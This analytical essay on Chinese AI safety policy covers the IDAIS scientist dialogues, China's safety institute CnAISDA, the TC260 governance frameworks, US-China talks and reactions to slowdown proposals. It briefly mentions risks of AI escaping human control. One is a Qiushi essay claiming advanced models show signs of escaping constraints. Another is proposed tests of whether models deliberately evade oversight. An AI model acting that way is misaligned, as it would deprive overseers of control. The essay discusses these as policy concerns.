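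The March 2024 meeting in Beijing is the best candidate for a direct effect. The scientists agreed that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, or help build weapons of mass destruction. The next day they presented this to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The page does not name the officials, and the organisers have a reason to report a warm reception. Carnegie's president signed the statement from the next meeting, held in Venice in early September 2024.

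Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, was one of the signatories in Beijing. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, which oblige developers to set out safeguards for their most capable models. Sheehan mentions the two signatures in sequence without connecting them. The Beijing meeting may well have helped persuade Zhipu to sign, but a young company competing with OpenAI could also have wanted to appear on the same list as its rival.

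The phrase "global public good" is weaker evidence of influence. The scientists applied it to AI safety in the English text of their October 2023 statement, and in July 2024 Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers published the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Its lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who had joined the second IDAIS meeting. But economists have long used the term, and the Chinese text of the 2023 statement has "common interest" (共同利益) instead.

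### The dispute over what "AI safety" means

Alex Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan in 2024, argued for the China Media Project in July 2025 that even if Chinese officials had become more concerned about AI safety, they might not mean the same thing by it as Western researchers. Colville saw a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese views on safety were converging with their own, and named Sheehan and Singer as examples. Singer had pointed to a December 2024 pledge by seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to adopt safeguards for their models. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a standard that the CAC released in March 2025.

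That standard requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In one set of sample questions, promoting human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. All three came from companies that had signed the pledge or helped draft the standard.

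Sheehan had partly anticipated this in the 2024 interview. He said the CCP's use of the term "AI safety" had begun to move from content control towards the Western meaning only in the previous year. He treated chatbot censorship and deepfake labels as matters of compliance with CAC rules, separate from the "AI safety" of the plenum decision. The standard Colville describes is part of that system of content control, so it does not refute Sheehan's reading of the plenum clause, which is based on a different document, issued by a different body.

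Colville's argument is stronger on the term itself. Sheehan said in the interview that "AI safety" in policy documents was "quite specifically referring" to loss of human control and other catastrophic risks. Ten days before the interview appeared, TC260 had used the same term in the title of a framework that also covered ideology and personal data. Chinese officials seem to have added catastrophic risk to the meaning of "AI safety" while keeping political control in it. Chinese and Western scientists can therefore agree about the danger of losing control of AI even though the tests a Chinese model must pass mostly cover other things.

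### A Chinese safety institute

Sheehan ended his essay with signs to watch for. An especially strong one would be a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in late 2023 to test advanced models. He had heard rumours that the government was considering one, and expected its mission, leadership and powers to reveal official priorities. The Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues studied it using dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese media and Party documents.

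They attribute it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Yao, Xue Lan, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements. The experts got the idea of a formal counterpart from the British and American institutes. At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to remarks by Tegmark. After the plenum, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai tried to become the Chinese institute, and some set up websites claiming the role. Foreign influence is easier to see here than anywhere in the 2024 essay, because the model was foreign and its Chinese advocates regularly met foreign scientists.

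However, the body they got was mainly for talking to foreigners. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Lab, so the government did not have to choose among them. As of June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 employees and £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

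Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA had any domestic role. It did not test models, and they describe no power to compel companies to act. Some of its members do test models, for instance to see whether they give advice on making dangerous chemicals, but they did so before CnAISDA existed. Fu wrote that it had government support, though the researchers could not establish which ministry had given it. They believe its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and that the government backed them mostly to take part in global discussions. Sheehan had suspected much the same motive behind China's signature at Bletchley.

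They still think CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. Their evidence is the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, where Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and the official summary called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The session came two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, so influence is possible. But seven months before the launch, the plenum decision had already used the vocabulary of early warning and emergency response for epidemics and disasters, and Xi's officials could have taken it from there.

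## Carnegie's analysis since 2025: domestic purposes and the uses of dialogue

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as the best American ones. That April, Xi warned the Politburo of "unprecedented risks" from AI. Singer and Sheehan argue in their July 2025 paper that China's leaders tighten their control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind, so good news such as R1's release strongly affects policy. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

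| Era | Leaders' view of China's technology | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States in key areas | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more say for the economic planning agency |
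| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with investment in AI start-ups down by almost half | Unsettled |

Singer and Sheehan think that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, when confidence recovered but the economy did not. The first era does not fit this pattern well, because growth was strong but the government thought China still had to catch up, and so left the industry alone. That leaves one clear tightening and one clear loosening, which is not much evidence for a cycle.

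Sheehan described the same history differently in a May 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He said that China was repeating with AI what it had done with the internet. It had first controlled the flow of information, then used the technology to help the economy, and was now starting to govern the wider social effects. As an example of the last stage, he cited a regulation on humanlike chatbots that officials had finalised that April, partly out of concern about addiction and children.

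Both accounts rest on domestic motives, although a foreign event such as the release of ChatGPT can change how strong the leadership feels. They explain how strictly China regulates AI better than they explain which dangers its officials have in mind. A confident leadership may want more control, but confidence alone would not make anyone worry about AI-designed pathogens. Ideas about particular risks must have another source, and foreign research is an obvious candidate.

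Singer and Sheehan give foreign ideas some credit, writing that in the period after ChatGPT "international conversations were beginning to increasingly shape China's governance structures". This claim goes further than Sheehan's 2024 essay, but they offer little support for it. They add that progress was slow and mostly limited to scientists. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the American delegation included technical experts who wanted to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities. The talks stalled.

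Their best evidence is the safety pledge that Chinese AI companies made in December 2024. They find "substantial similarities" between it and the commitments that companies from around the world, including China's Zhipu, had made at an international summit in Seoul seven months before. Because the two texts can be compared, this is probably the clearest case in the Carnegie work of such a meeting affecting a Chinese document, though the pledge was voluntary.

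China's renewed confidence may also make dialogue harder. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. If the government tightens control whenever it feels confident, Chinese scientists may have fewer chances to meet foreign colleagues just as their models become more dangerous.

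### The second safety framework

In September 2025 TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it. Version 2.0 covers catastrophic risks at greater length than the first version. Sheehan and Singer examined the changes a month later.

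One of them concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies had released many of these with the government's general support. The drafters now warned that a defect in such a model could spread to all the products built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject, but they are unsatisfied with the proposed remedy, which is to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly.

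The drafters also feared that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They advised developers to keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. To prevent loss of control, they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new version had made existential risks a policy consideration.

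Whether these passages reflect what Chinese officials think depends partly on whom the drafters wrote for. If they mainly wanted to impress foreign governments, the passages are part of China's diplomacy. Some evidence supports this reading. The drafters said the first version was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the second contains a few calls for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats.

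Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge the framework to be mainly domestic. The CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where it would have had a foreign audience. At the UN, China presented a different initiative, on using AI throughout the economy. The first version of the framework had also led to domestic work, with TC260 drafting a plan within four months for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

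This reasoning is persuasive for the framework as a whole, but less so for the passages on catastrophe. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention covered the labelling of AI-generated content, an old concern of the CAC. Drafters could have written most of the document for Chinese regulators and still added a few pages for foreign readers. Later evidence makes this less likely. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that early in 2026 China had set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. He had also asked people involved in the framework what the new passages meant, and they said the issues were on the agenda but they had not yet decided what to think about them. People repeating a diplomatic line would probably have sounded more certain.

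Rules written for a domestic audience can still draw on foreign ideas. The rules on deep synthesis were for Chinese companies, but Chinese journalists had learned about deepfakes from American research. The passage on weapons may have a similar history. In the same interview, Sheehan said that Americans who worry about AI safety quickly bring up terrorists with bioweapons, whereas people in China had long been more sceptical of that risk. He suggested that this was because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, called this explanation "a bad take", since the Party always plans for the worst, but he accepted that China had been less concerned. If China was less concerned, the drafters may well have taken the idea from abroad. But no one has traced the passage to a foreign text, and the spread of China's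 own open-weight models gave the drafters a separate reason to think about misuse.

The interview also contains the closest Sheehan has come to a general explanation. He said that Chinese discussion of AI safety had changed "largely in response to the development of the technology", and also because groups within China had promoted the issue and gained some traction with the leadership. He did not mention meetings with foreigners, but he was describing the domestic debate at that point, so the omission may mean little. Much of the technology he was referring to was also American. He thought the biggest recent change was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capacity for cyberattacks had alarmed Washington that spring.

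### "AI safety in parallel"

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up official talks on AI. Gewirtz recalled that when the Biden administration had earlier asked to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, China at first gave it "a cold shoulder". China agreed later, once it saw that the world expected leadership from the two countries and that talking carried little risk. Gewirtz did not know whether the Americans had persuaded the Chinese or they had given in to repeated requests. His account is decent evidence that persistent diplomacy can change what China is willing to discuss, but it does not show that Chinese leaders changed their beliefs.

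In July 2026, Sheehan set out what he wanted from the new talks, under the name "AI safety in parallel". He assumes that binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now. He expects each country to develop AI and reduce its risks for its own national security, whatever the other does, so he thinks the most important decisions will be domestic.

Dialogue still has two uses. The first is to make each country better at safety. Sheehan wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Research on frontier safety is newer in China, and he told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' tests for such risks were "nowhere near" those of American companies. He thinks Chinese companies do little voluntary testing because they spend so much effort complying with their government's rules. Americans could learn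 from China's experience of registering models and writing technical standards.

Sharing tests is risky because someone who learns how to detect a dangerous ability may also learn how to build it. Sheehan proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The numbers are hypothetical, and he does not say how anyone would measure them. Where technical exchange seems too risky, he suggests having the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

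The second use of dialogue is to show each side what the other understands. Without this information, leaders in each country will assume that the other is neglecting safety in order to win. Sheehan argues that a long conversation shows whether people have thought seriously about a risk, which helps predict what they will do, though he does not expect American officials to believe their counterparts' promises. His argument seems plausible for the experts in the room, but such conversations are a less reliable guide to what a government will do, because its delegates may know far more about the subject than the leaders who make the decisions.

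Sheehan rejects any bargain in which the United States relaxes its export controls on chips in exchange for China doing more on safety. He argues that safety is a complex, changing problem that requires people who want to solve it, and that a government acting only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only chips, he writes, the Americans should walk away. His proposal therefore assumes that China already has some concern of its own about safety. Dialogue would help China act on that concern more competently, but he does not rely on dialogue to create it.

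OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked for much more, saying in September 2026 that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The argument for a deal is that neither country may dare to slow down alone. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement that both sides could enforce would remove the dilemma, but better tests and information would not.

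Sheehan partly accepts this, and told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that the dilemma "is real". But he doubted that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a permanent and decisive advantage, and said that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. If there is no such advantage, losing the race would be less disastrous, and each country would have more freedom to be careful on its own. But parallel efforts may be too weak if he is wrong, and he concedes in the July article that his approach "might well prove insufficient".

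The results so far are closer to his proposal than to Altman's. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down. In November, after another meeting with Xi, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's record of that meeting gave few details.

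### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

The debate over slowing AI development allows a rough comparison of how Chinese officials treat a foreign proposal when it includes an attack on China and when it does not. In June and July 2026, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said safety might require slower development. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond and no major policy debate followed.

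In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei raised the same idea and wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Another target was "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

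Within days a foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, described it as a "Cold War script". Editorial writers at the *Global Times* and *China Daily* saw a two-step plan to hold back Chinese companies and then use the American lead to set global rules without China.

The contrast with the summer supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view that officials were responding to the attack on China, but the two cases differed in other ways. The spokesperson was replying to a question about the essay, and Xi was due in Washington twelve days after it appeared. The earlier silence also does not show that officials would have welcomed a slowdown without the chip controls, since they may have seen no need to comment.

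Coverage in the *Global Times* has included both warnings about shared risks and suspicion of American motives. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Chinese experts who blamed the Americans for treating AI as a race but also said that no winner could escape its risks. Two days later, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that experts thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. If this suspicion is widespread, Americans would not overcome it just by leaving chips out of the next proposal.

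Sheehan and Zhuang distinguish the scepticism they found outside the government from rejection. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Sceptics might change their minds if the details changed, for instance if the two countries found a way to check that both had slowed down, while someone who rejects the idea because it comes from a rival will not. Their account of influential advisers interested in a slowdown comes from conversations, so readers cannot tell how many such advisers there are or how close they are to the leadership.

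Two weeks after the article, some prominent advisers sounded less open. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it because of "one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) takes these remarks from a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Gao had also put his name to the 2021 paper on the catastrophic dangers of AGI, so a Chinese scientist can accept a foreign warning and still reject the remedy foreigners propose. His remarks somewhat weaken the distinction between scepticism and rejection, though advisers may be more open in private than on a public panel.

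### AGI and the essay in *Qiushi*

Sheehan gave Thompson another reason why American arguments may not persuade China's leaders. He said people in the United States interpret every safety incident and mathematical breakthrough as a sign of whether AGI is close. Xi, he said, sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, and China's political leadership judges new evidence "without the conclusion in mind".

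This applies to politicians more than to companies. Thompson also mentions a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder says he is committed to building AGI, and quotes an economist, Martin Chorzempa, who thinks Chinese companies take the goal more seriously than most people believe. But if Sheehan is right about the leaders, they do not accept the premise of an argument that assumes superintelligence is approaching. An argument based on a model that can already break into computer systems does not need that premise. Even so, Sheehan had heard conflicting reports about how Mythos affected Chinese officials. Some treated it as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

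On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the CCP Central Committee, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. The author wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

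The vocabulary resembles Western writing on AI risk, including the Nick Bostrom book that Gao and his co-authors had cited five years before. The match is not exact, since some Chinese readers take the phrase (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The wording suggests that the idea came from abroad, but does not show how it reached the journal. The passage is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on faked audio of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It may express the journal's view rather than a new policy. But the editors evidently stood by it, because the website of the CCP Central Committee's journal reprinted the whole paragraph on 27 November.

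Qing's remedies in the essay for the CCP Central Committee's journal are much more familiar than the warning. Qing recommends monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, the measures in the official summary of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session, but does not call for a slowdown. Qing wants every country to choose its own form of regulation, and wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also complains that export controls and rivalry have made it hard to cooperate on joint risk assessment, which is close to the subject Sheehan most wants the two governments to discuss.
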